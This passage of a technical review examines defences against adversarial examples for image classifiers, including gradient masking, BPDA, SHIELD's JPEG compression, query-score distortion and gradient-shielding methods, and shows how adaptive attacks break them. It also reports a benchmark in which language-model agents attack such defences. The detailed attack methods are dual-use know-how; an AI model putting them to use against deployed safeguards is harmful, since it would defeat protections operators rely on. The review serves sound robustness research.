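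Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported the mistake in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Against the correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 runs, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong class less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. However, adversarial examples computed on the same network without pruning succeeded against the defence 70 per cent of the time. An attack that ignores the defence shouldn't do better than one that takes it into account, so Dhillon and Carlini suspected gradient masking.

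Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, keeping the pruning when they ran the network but not when they computed the gradient. This reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent, so the defence had failed, though the first attack had not shown it. They found the mistake only because both teams had published their code. They also warn that BPDA makes many attacks worse unless the attacker applies it carefully, because the gradient it supplies is wrong.

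### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD. With full access to the model, the iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
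- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Such an attacker can replace the image completely, so every attack should succeed.
- Random search, with perhaps 100,000 samples within the budget, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The original results for thermometer encoding had already shown the second sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80 per cent.

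Tramèr and colleagues found the third sign in a defence based on error-correcting codes, which combines many networks that each learn a different two-way split of the classes. Its inventors reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be only 10 per cent. The inventors had cited the steep fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further. It didn't because the code contained a numerically unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials. After removing it and strengthening the attack, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

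Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence may have masked gradients without showing any of these signs. Most of the signs come from comparing attacks with one another, and the comparison may look normal if every attack tried is too weak. In Gomes's failed run of adversarial training, for example, PGD beat FGSM by a wide margin, as it should on any network, even though the gradients were masked.

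Gomes wanted to treat masking as a matter of degree and measure how much of it a network has. Such a measure would take less work than designing a new attack for every defence, but measures of how smoothly an attack proceeds can't replace a measurement of robustness. Durgule followed PGD step by step on small networks that classify pictures of clothes, using 3,000 images per network. He recorded the loss at each step and the angle between successive gradients. Both were much the same in adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps PGD needed to fool a network distinguished them better, but a masked gradient would also make PGD take longer, so a high step count can't rule out masking.

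### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that they needed to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and report the results for all of them. Existing techniques were enough to weaken the defences. The table shows the results that can be compared directly by accuracy on CIFAR-10.

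| Defence (Tramèr and colleagues) | l-infinity budget | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
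| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors with a separate classifier | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors alone | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Every result above 15 per cent in the last column involves adversarial training, which seems to account for most of the robustness that remained. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others and averages the predictions, had 43.9 per cent accuracy under the new attack, compared with 42.5 per cent for the underlying network without the defence. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, may provide a little robustness of its own. Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and attacked the remaining classifier directly. They could not get its accuracy below 10 per cent, even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples.

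The earlier tests had failed for several reasons. The original test of the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, ran PGD for only ten steps, which was too few. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48 to 26 per cent, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10 per cent. Three attempts per image reduced it to 7 per cent, and a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced it to zero.

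In other cases, the attack had the wrong goal. The detector in "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the class scores change in an unusual way. This detects ordinary attacks easily, because PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the label. "The Odds are Odd" reported that the detector still caught 71.4 per cent of attacks when they used EOT. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they added EOT, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the altered images.

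Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences before publishing. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Another detector counted PGD steps to judge how close an image was to the decision boundary. Its code omitted the sign function from PGD, so the steps became tiny whenever the network was confident. The team behind it said this was intentional, but Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

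### The k-winners-take-all activation

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) hid the gradient on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, whereas most inventors of other defences hid it by accident. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples without losing accuracy, and asked whether the examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". Their method replaces the ReLU with an activation function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the strongest version, k is a tenth of the layer's size.

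Suppose a layer has outputs of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and k is 1, so the layer keeps only the 0.50 and sets the others to zero. If a neuron in the next layer has weights of 3 and −3 for the first two outputs, it receives 1.50. If a small perturbation raises the second output to 0.51, the layer keeps that output instead, and the neuron receives −1.53. The gradient at the original input doesn't reflect this jump, because the second output has no effect on the next layer there.

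Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a layer with random weights, these jumps get closer together as the layer gets wider. A tiny perturbation is then almost certain to cross one. They also argued that the jumps seldom interfere with training, because a small change in the weights alters the winners for only a few training images. They doubted that BPDA would work, because they knew of no smooth function that resembles the whole network, and approximation errors would build up from layer to layer.

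The activation reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 92.9 to 89.3 per cent. Under the strongest of several attacks, including PGD, it raised robust accuracy from zero to 13.1 per cent after ordinary training, and from 43.6 to 50.7 per cent after adversarial training. (Tramèr and colleagues cite the last figure as 50.0.)

Xiao and colleagues also checked for one sign of gradient masking. They attacked the defended network with adversarial examples computed on other networks, including an independently trained copy of it. These succeeded less often than white-box attacks, which they counted in the defence's favour. But Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so such attacks can seldom disprove a claim of 50 per cent robustness or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of defences against attackers without access to the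 model, also calls this test weak. Xiao and colleagues had not tried a query attack on the defended network itself.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction close to an image. The scores stayed almost constant, jumped, and stayed constant again within a change of 0.1 per cent of the pixel range, so a gradient computed on one flat section describes only that section.

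The jumps still follow an overall trend, like a staircase. If each stair is 0.001 wide and 0.1 high, the slope is zero on each one, but two points 0.03 apart differ in height by about 3. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope of the loss from 20,000 random points around the image, spread over a distance similar to the perturbation budget. They took 100 attack steps this way. They call this a black-box attack and had planned to use differences in the loss, but the formula they print averages gradients.

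The attack reduced accuracy to zero for the network with ordinary training and to 0.16 per cent for the one with adversarial training. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the same network with ReLUs had 43.6 per cent accuracy after adversarial training, so the new activation cancelled out the benefit of that training. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used during training could not find the worst perturbations, so the network didn't learn to resist them.

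The attack tests 20,000 altered versions of an image at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. Breaking the defence therefore takes a lot of computation, but Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack does not make a model more robust, and that a threat model should not limit the attacker to a few thousand steps.

### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. An expert has to read the code, guess where the weakness lies and test the guess, which limits how many defences anyone re-tests.

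Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do this work. They searched more than 600,000 research papers for defences with public code, and got 51 implementations from 46 papers to run. They added 24 defences that the creators of an online course on evaluating robustness had rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. They gave an agent (a language model that can read files and run programs) each defence's code and 1,000 images to alter. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

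| Language model (Carlini and colleagues) | Course exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (reported as 13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

One figure caption in the paper lists the older model's count as 9 of the 51 research implementations instead of 6. On either count, the older model did far better on the exercises than on the research code.

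The agent worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations to classify images correctly in the required format, and made 22 of those differentiable. It then successfully attacked 13 with FGSM and 11 with PGD. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that just added up the pixel values. The agents never found a way to repair a gradient that existed but pointed in a useless direction. Old software caused many of the other failures, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library.

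These scores are a rough guide at best. Carlini and colleagues had to simplify some defences to get them running, so breaking one in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original is broken. A perfect score may be impossible, because a well-trained robust network can keep more than half of its accuracy under any attack. Both models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't measure what newer systems can do. The researchers suggest extending the benchmark to defences of language models, several of which also failed against adaptive attacks in 2025.

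## SHIELD, a defence by JPEG compression

SHIELD compresses each photograph as a JPEG and then labels it by a vote among four networks. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Shield* against attackers who did not know about it. A year later, five of its eight inventors and Cory Cornelius of Intel re-tested it against attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the defence. Their results bear on how much of the protection came from removing perturbations and how much from secrecy.

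### What compression does to a perturbation

JPEG discards details that people hardly notice. It separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at a lower resolution, and splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then describes each block by 64 coefficients, which give the strengths of 64 wave patterns from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. In the last lossy step, quantisation, it replaces each coefficient c with

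$$c'=s\cdot\operatorname{round}(c/s).$$

The step size s comes from a table, and is generally larger for fine patterns and at lower quality settings.

Suppose s is 10 and c is 23, which is rounded to 20. If a perturbation raises c to 24.5, the result is still 20. But if c starts at 24, the same perturbation raises it to 25.5, and the result changes from 20 to 30. Quantisation therefore erases most small changes and enlarges the few that cross a rounding threshold. Das and colleagues expected quantisation to favour the defender, because ordinary attacks put much of their perturbation into the fine patterns that JPEG suppresses most.

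Rounding also hides the gradient, since its derivative is zero almost everywhere. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which perturbs photographs to protect them from deepfake software, describes a simple fix called the straight-through estimator. This form of BPDA ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, so the optimiser can move the perturbation into coarser patterns that survive compression.

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG compression often reversed small FGSM perturbations but not larger ones, and concluded that it could not be a defence by itself. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), an earlier paper from the group behind SHIELD, found that stronger compression reduced errors only up to a point, after which they rose again, possibly because the compression damaged the image too much for the network to classify it correctly.

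### The parts of SHIELD

SHIELD adds three things to ordinary JPEG compression. First, it picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random for each block, on a scale where 100 means the least compression. A 299-by-299 image has 1,444 blocks, counting the partial ones at the edges, so the number of possible combinations has 870 digits. An attacker doesn't need to prepare for each combination, because JPEG quantises the blocks separately. It is roughly enough to find changes to each block that survive all four quality levels.

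Second, Das and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 network on compressed images, once for each of the four qualities. They called this "vaccination" and did it so that SHIELD could compress images heavily without losing much accuracy. Third, SHIELD classifies each image by a majority vote of the four retrained networks.

Only the compression is meant to remove the perturbation. The rounding and the random quality levels make the gradient hard to compute. The vote does too, because counting votes has no useful derivative. In the original test, the retraining also gave SHIELD weights that the attacker had never seen.

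That test used all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The attacker computed each perturbation on the original ResNet-50, without the compression.

| Defence (Das and colleagues) | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | Iterated FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 10.29% | 7.49% | 18.40% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95% | 74.37% | 52.52% | 44.00% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 67.32% | 62.43% | 55.81% |
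| SHIELD | 72.11% | 71.85% | 65.63% | 59.29% |

FGSM reduced the undefended network's accuracy by 57.19 percentage points. With SHIELD, accuracy under the same attack was 16.3 points below the undefended network's accuracy on clean images, and SHIELD itself caused about 3.5 points of that drop.

The Carlini-Wagner column is weak evidence of robustness. Even compression at quality 100, which barely changes an image, restored almost all the lost accuracy, because this attack stops just past the decision boundary. An attacker who expected compression would go further past it.

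### The re-test with full knowledge

*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) also reports a mistake in the original evaluation. Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images failed against the published code but worked against another implementation with the same settings. The published code cropped each image to its centre before classifying it, a step normally used only in training, and the original attacks had not allowed for this. Further experiments showed that the cropping contributed significantly to the reported robustness, so the team left it out of the re-test.

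The team attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. For each image, the target was the class that the networks considered least likely. They replaced JPEG's rounding with a differentiable approximation by Richard Shin and Dawn Song, and replaced the vote with an average of the networks' logits. To deal with the random qualities, they averaged over all four as well:

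$$\frac{1}{|Q|\,|E|}\sum_{M\in E}\ \sum_{q\in Q} f\big(\mathrm{JPEG}(x,q),M\big).$$

Here E is the set of four networks, Q is the set of four qualities, and f gives the logits of network M for the compressed image. Each step therefore uses 16 sets of logits. Each term in the average compresses the whole image at one quality, whereas SHIELD mixes qualities between blocks. Perturbations computed this way still worked against SHIELD.

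SHIELD classified only 17 of the 1,000 altered images correctly. In 64.3 per cent of cases it gave the label that the attacker had chosen. This is a demanding test because there were 1,000 classes and the target was the least likely one.

Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too alike, because all had started from the same trained weights. A perturbation that pushes one network towards a particular class is more likely to do the same to a similar network, so the attacker can win the vote more easily. They trained four new networks from scratch on compressed images. The average cosine similarity between the weights of two networks was 0.64 in the original group and 0.42 in the new one. Against the new group, the attacker obtained the chosen label in 48.9 per cent of cases.

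The group of dissimilar networks classified only slightly more attacked images correctly, 22 instead of 17. The networks could all be wrong even when they gave different labels. Weight similarity is also a crude measure, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weight vector without changing what it computes. The dissimilar group was also more accurate before any attack, at 77.0 per cent compared with 63.3, so the two groups differed in more than their similarity.

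A budget of 16/255 is large, and SHIELD might have done better at a smaller one, but later results for JPEG alone make a large improvement unlikely. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put JPEG compression in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. An attack using 400 steps of PGD with a budget of only 2/255 reduced accuracy to 1.44 per cent.

### Learned compression

Räber and colleagues also tested neural networks trained to compress images. At a budget of 8/255, they compared an attack that didn't account for the compression with the best of several attacks designed for it, all using ten steps.

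| Compression before ResNet-50 (Räber and colleagues) | No attack | Unaware attacker | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 21.18% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. When the researchers ran PGD directly through it, accuracy stayed at 78.72 per cent, and replacing its gradient with random numbers made almost no difference. When they trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient instead, accuracy fell to 0.02 per cent.

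CRDR's realism setting controls how much plausible detail it invents to replace what compression removed. More realism gave more robustness, and Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain this. They found that the loss was about equally uneven at both settings. But part of the advantage depended on the attack being short. In a longer test on 5,000 images, the accuracy of the high-realism version at 8/255 fell from 24.36 per cent after 10 steps to 10.86 after 50 and 6.46 after 400. The low-realism version ended at 1.52 per cent, so realism still helped, but by far less than in the table. Adding CRDR to eleven networks that were already robust made all of them less accurate under attack.

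All these tests assume that the attacker alters the image before the defender compresses it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter the image after compression. This attacker doesn't need a gradient through the compression, and JPEG's rounding offers no protection.

### Results by attacker knowledge

Cornelius and colleagues defined four threat models for SHIELD. The table gives the results for SHIELD's original networks, ordered from the least informed attacker to the best informed.

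| What the attacker has (Cornelius and colleagues) | Accuracy | Chosen label obtained |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | not applicable |
| Architecture only; unaware of the defence | 38.1% | 0% |
| Architecture and defence settings; trains four substitutes | 21.4% | 0% |
| Defence settings and the weights of one network | 20.3% | not stated |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

Even the least informed attacker lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. An attacker who knew the defence but had none of its weights lowered it by a further 17 points. With only one substitute network, an attacker reduced accuracy to 30.3 per cent, and four substitutes were about as useful as one of the real networks.

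Cornelius and colleagues think it realistic to keep weights secret, for example by running the networks on a company's own servers. They do not think the type of defence can stay secret, because few defences are known and an attacker can try them all. The random JPEG qualities meet the condition Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret, since SHIELD draws new ones for every image, but they add little protection when an attacker can average over the four possible qualities. Keeping the weights secret protects more, but they are hard to replace if they leak.

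The value of the remaining protection depends on the application. In the re-test, attackers without the model's weights could not make it output a label of their choice. That would make it harder to impersonate a particular person to a face-recognition system, but an attacker who only needs to pass as any authorised user might still succeed. Cornelius and colleagues call their figures upper bounds on robustness and expect query-based attacks to do better.

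### Distorting the answers to queries

Many online services return a score for each class, and a query attack can use these scores. Square Attack, one of the strongest, changes random squares of the image and keeps a change if it reduces the margin, the top class's score minus the runner-up's. A defender can distort the reported margin without changing the label.

A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) reverses the slope. In its linear version, a real improvement for the attacker usually looks like a setback. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) attacked AAA with a version of Square Attack that reverses its goal whenever it stops making progress. On one ImageNet network, this reduced accuracy from 79.9 to 17.5 per cent for the linear version, and from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent for a wavy version meant to resist such reversals.

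Their own defence divides the range of margins into intervals and switches rapidly between a rising and a falling slope inside each one. Its accuracy on the same network never fell below 66.3 per cent under four search tactics, with up to 2,500 queries per image. But an attacker who knows the formula can calculate the true margin from the reported one, which none of the four tactics does. With the published settings, each interval is 6 units long. The falling slope always gives values in the lowest 30 per cent of the interval, and the rising slope gives values above that. A reported margin of 0.9 is 15 per cent of the way up the interval, which puts it halfway along the falling slope, so the true margin is 3.

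Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a distortion that is harder to undo because it depends on the network's own derivatives. If ŷ is the true list of probabilities, the defence looks for a nearby list ỹ that solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\,\nabla_x\tilde f(x)\big\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat y-\tilde y\|_1\le 0.5,$$

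where f is the true margin and f̃ is the margin that the attacker sees. The aim is to make the two gradients point in different directions. The defence solves the problem only approximately, then restores the original top class if it has changed.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 12.75/255 and at most 1,000 queries per image, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.38 to 30.71 per cent. The theory behind it suggests that it slows attacks rather than stopping them. Javeri and colleagues proved that, for very small steps, the chance that an attacker misjudges a random step is at least the angle between the visible and true gradients divided by 180 degrees. In their CIFAR-10 measurements the average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees, which puts that minimum at about 15 per cent. At any angle below 90 degrees, an attacker who follows the visible gradient still moves towards a smaller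 true margin.

Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive tests, both using Square Attack on one ImageNet network, a vision transformer. Averaging ten answers, as in EOT, succeeded on 24.04 per cent of images. Pendulum, an attack that reverses direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.12 per cent. The highest success rates in the corresponding tests of other defences were 40.53 per cent against AAA and 36.19 per cent against a defence that rescales the logits at random.

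However, ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.83 per cent of images against the new defence on the same type of network. Neither of the two adaptive attacks was designed for this defence, and both were weaker than Square Attack, which ignores it. Averaging could hardly have helped, because the defence always gives the same answer for the same image. The tests also don't show what an attacker could do with many more than 1,000 queries, or with a substitute network trained on the answers.

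The defence also slows classification for honest users and alters the probabilities they receive. Each classification takes about 15 per cent longer. On ImageNet, the average l1 distance between true and reported probabilities was 0.58, above the nominal limit of 0.5. A distance of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others.

Because the label never changes, the decision boundary stays the same, and every adversarial example for the original network still works. An attacker can search for one using labels alone. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence neither helps nor hinders such attacks. The same reasoning applies to gradient confusion, which Javeri and colleagues tested only against attacks that use scores. Label-only attacks usually need more queries, so distorting the scores can still help a service that limits queries or watches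 for suspicious sequences of them.

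## Gradient concealment and gradient shielding

Researchers have used names such as "gradient shielding" for attacks as well as defences. In *Adversarial examples generation system based on gradient shielding of restricted region*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2020) built an attack that changes only part of each image. They called the method a "gradient mask", but it is unrelated to gradient masking. In the simplest attack of this kind, the attacker multiplies the input gradient by 1 inside a chosen region and by 0 outside it, then takes the usual step.

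Restricting an attack to a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image leaves 768 of the 3,072 colour values to change. If a linear classifier's weights were all the same size, this would reduce the shift in its score to a quarter, so the attacker needs a region where the gradient is large. Hu and colleagues took their idea from object detection, where programs look for the key regions of a picture, and report a high success rate with small perturbations. Largely the same group proposed another such attack, meant to transfer well between networks, in *Restricted Region Based Iterative Gradient Method for Non-Targeted Attack* (2020). The term "gradient shielding" also appears in the title of a later paper on the vulnerability of deep networks, *Gradient Shielding* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2021).

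The other methods with names like these are defences that interfere with the gradient. One does so when an attacker computes it, another by enlarging the trained network's weights, and the third during training.

### A layer that scrambles the gradient

*Gradient Concealment* (2022) adds a layer to the network that hardly changes the numbers passing through it but gives them an enormous derivative. For an input x, the layer's output and slope are

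$$h(x)=x+a\sin(wx),\qquad h'(x)=1+aw\cos(wx),$$

with a = 10⁻⁸ and w = 10²⁰. A sine is never larger than 1, so the output differs from the input by at most 10⁻⁸. But aw is 10¹², so the slope can lie anywhere between about minus and plus a trillion.

At x = 0.5, the sine is about 0.34 and the cosine about −0.94. The layer turns 0.5 into 0.5000000034, with a slope of about −940 billion. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 2 as the layer's output increases. The attacker should raise x, but the chain rule gives a derivative of about −1.9 trillion, so FGSM lowers x. At x = 0.25, the cosine is about 0.17, so the derivative is still far too large but has the right sign.

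The cosine is negative for about half of all inputs, so the gradient's sign is wrong about half the time. If the layer comes first in the network, an FGSM perturbation is no better than randomly raising or lowering each colour value. Such random changes barely moved the score in the earlier linear classifier example.

Over the distances that attackers use, the layer has almost no effect. If x rises by 8/255, the output rises by the same amount to within 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the average slope is within a millionth of 1. The sine wave repeats every 6 × 10⁻²⁰, so its slope at one point does not show how it changes the output over a step as long as 8/255.

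Rounding makes the mismatch even greater. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and larger numbers are further apart. Adding 10⁻⁸ to a number above 0.25, or subtracting it, therefore gives the same number after rounding. The layer leaves these inputs unchanged when the network classifies an image, but the software still uses the formula for h′ to compute the gradient.

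### Leaving the layer out

The formula also suggests an attack in which the attacker runs the network with the layer in place but treats the layer's slope as 1 when computing the gradient. This is the simplest form of BPDA. It gives the gradient of the original network at a point where the numbers entering the next layer differ by at most 10⁻⁸ from those in the undefended network. PGD can then find essentially the same perturbations as it would without the defence.

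Those perturbations also fool the defended network, apart from a few borderline cases. Let m be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one on an altered image. To a first approximation, the layer can change m by at most

$$10^{-8}\cdot\|\nabla m\|_1,$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the layer's output. If the norm is 20, the change is at most 0.0000002. Only adversarial examples that win by less than that could fail.

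This conclusion is derived from the formula, not from an experiment, and *Gradient Concealment* does not include an adaptive attack. The same reasoning applies to attackers who don't know about the layer. An attacker who computes a perturbation on an ordinary copy of the network never uses the scrambled gradient, and a query attack receives practically the same scores as it would without the layer.

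A larger value of a would not solve the problem. If a were about as large as the perturbation budget, the layer would act like fixed noise on its inputs. An attacker could average out this noise by computing gradients at many nearby points, much as EOT does for random defences.

### Gradient inhibition

In *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) arrived at their defence by studying compressed networks. To save memory, a program can sort a network's weights into random groups and store one value per group. They compressed a handwritten-digit classifier this way to as little as one sixty-fourth of its size. Its accuracy fell only from 99.29 to 99.13 per cent, and attacks succeeded less often.

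The most compressed network had weights spread over about four times the original range, and its gradients were smaller. The share of gradients with an absolute value between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 fell from about 68 to 19 per cent, while the share between 10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻¹⁵ rose from about 1 to 32 per cent. Liu and colleagues concluded that larger weights make the network more confident, which shrinks the gradient of the loss.

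Gradient inhibition enlarges the weights directly, after training:

$$w\leftarrow w+\tau\cdot\operatorname{sign}(w).$$

With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.15 and a weight of −0.02 becomes −0.12. Liu and colleagues recommend enlarging the weights near the output, for example in the last fully connected layer. The larger weights spread the class scores further apart, and the softmax saturates, as it does after defensive distillation.

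On MNIST, the method reduced the average success rate of FGSM from 87.99 to 4.77 per cent across compressed and uncompressed networks. On CIFAR-10, the average over four networks fell from 86.74 to 4.64 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Liu and colleagues took the near-zero gradients as a sign that the method might eliminate adversarial perturbations.

The MNIST result doesn't measure robustness, because the attack was allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, as in the test of error-correcting codes. The network would give every image the same label, so the attack should succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The 4.77 per cent success rate therefore shows only that FGSM failed to find adversarial examples that must exist.

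The budget argument does not settle the CIFAR-10 result. Unlike multiplying all the scores by 100, adding a fixed amount to every weight can move the decision boundary, because it enlarges small weights proportionally more than large ones. The network may therefore have become slightly more or less robust. Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the network, but tested the defence only with FGSM and a version of it for compressed networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack, published two years earlier, would have been a better test because it uses the logits and avoids the softmax.

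### How Adaptive Gradient Shielding works

*Adaptive Gradient Shielding for Consistent Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning* (Qassim, Reginal and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.4 per cent accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was 93.2 per cent.

The method works on channels. Each channel in a convolutional layer is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. During training, the program compares each clean image with an adversarial version and gives channel k a sensitivity score:

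$$S_k=\alpha\,\frac{\Delta F_k}{\max_j\Delta F_j}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{G_k}{\max_j G_j}.$$

ΔF_k is the average change in the channel between the two versions, and G_k is the average size of the loss's derivative with respect to the channel. The published value of α is 0.6.

The paper illustrates this with a layer of five channels. Channel 3 has the largest change, 0.315, and the largest derivative, 0.291. Both fractions are therefore 1, so its score must be 1 for any α, but the paper lists 0.93. Channel 1 has a change of 0.124 and a derivative of 0.087, which gives a score of 0.36, not the listed 0.42.

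The program then uses the scores to decide how much to damp each channel's gradient. It also estimates how much to smooth each channel's features. A small extra network, the controller, adjusts the strength of the damping. Finally, the program combines the average and spread of each channel on clean and adversarial images, and penalises the network if the result differs too much from the clean values.

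### Damping the gradient during training

The damping multiplies each channel's gradient by 1 − λ, where λ is closer to 1 for more sensitive channels. With the paper's settings, before the controller makes any adjustment, a channel with no sensitivity keeps about 43 per cent of its gradient and the most sensitive channel keeps about 13 per cent. The method therefore damps every channel substantially, although Qassim and colleagues describe it as selective.

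This damping affects how the weights change during training. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function of its input, and an attacker can compute its gradient with the ordinary chain rule, without λ. If the software still applied λ to the gradient, the attacker could leave it out, as with the concealment layer. Qassim and colleagues deny that their damping is gradient masking, and they are right about a finished network whose gradient is computed without λ. But for the same reason, the damping doesn't shield that network's gradient, so it can help only if it leads training to more robust weights.

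Adam, the optimiser listed in the paper, probably weakens that effect. It divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If λ changes slowly, as intended, it scales both the gradient and the running average, so it mostly cancels out for the weights that produce the channel. The damping can still change how much each channel influences the layers before it. However, the paper's algorithm uses plain gradient descent, where λ does not cancel out.

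The direction of the damping is also unclear, because one formula multiplies the gradient by 1 − λ and a later one multiplies it by λ. With the settings above, λ runs from about 0.57 for a channel with no sensitivity to 0.87 for the most sensitive one. Under the second formula, the most sensitive channel would keep the largest share of its gradient, the opposite of what Qassim and colleagues intend.

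A similar reversal occurs when the program combines the statistics. Qassim and colleagues want the most vulnerable channels to rely most on clean images, but their formula for the average gives clean images a weight of only 50 per cent for the most sensitive channel and about 67 per cent for the least sensitive.

### Smoothing with features from the clean image

The smoothing step blends each number in a channel with the average of its neighbours. The amount of blending depends on

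$$E_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\big(F_k(x_{\text{adv}})_{i,j}-F_k(x)_{i,j}\big)^2,$$

where F_k(x) and F_k(x_adv) are the channel's values for the clean and the attacked image, and H and W are the height and width of the grid. The training program has both images. A deployed classifier receives only one image and doesn't know whether anyone has altered it, so it can't compute E_k.

Qassim and colleagues don't explain what their network does when it has no clean image, although they discuss how little the smoothing slows it down in use. The network could reuse blending amounts stored during training. The smoothing would then be a fixed weighted average, so an attacker could differentiate through it.

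The algorithm in the paper gives a different formula for the smoothed features:

$$\hat F_k=\mu F_k(x)+(1-\mu)F_k(x_{\text{adv}}).$$

With the listed μ of 1.2, the formula gives 1.2 times the clean features minus 0.2 times the attacked ones. The network could learn to match this result during training, but using the formula in a test would give the network the clean image's features and make accuracy "under attack" meaningless. The paper does not specify which smoothing formula, if either, the tests used.

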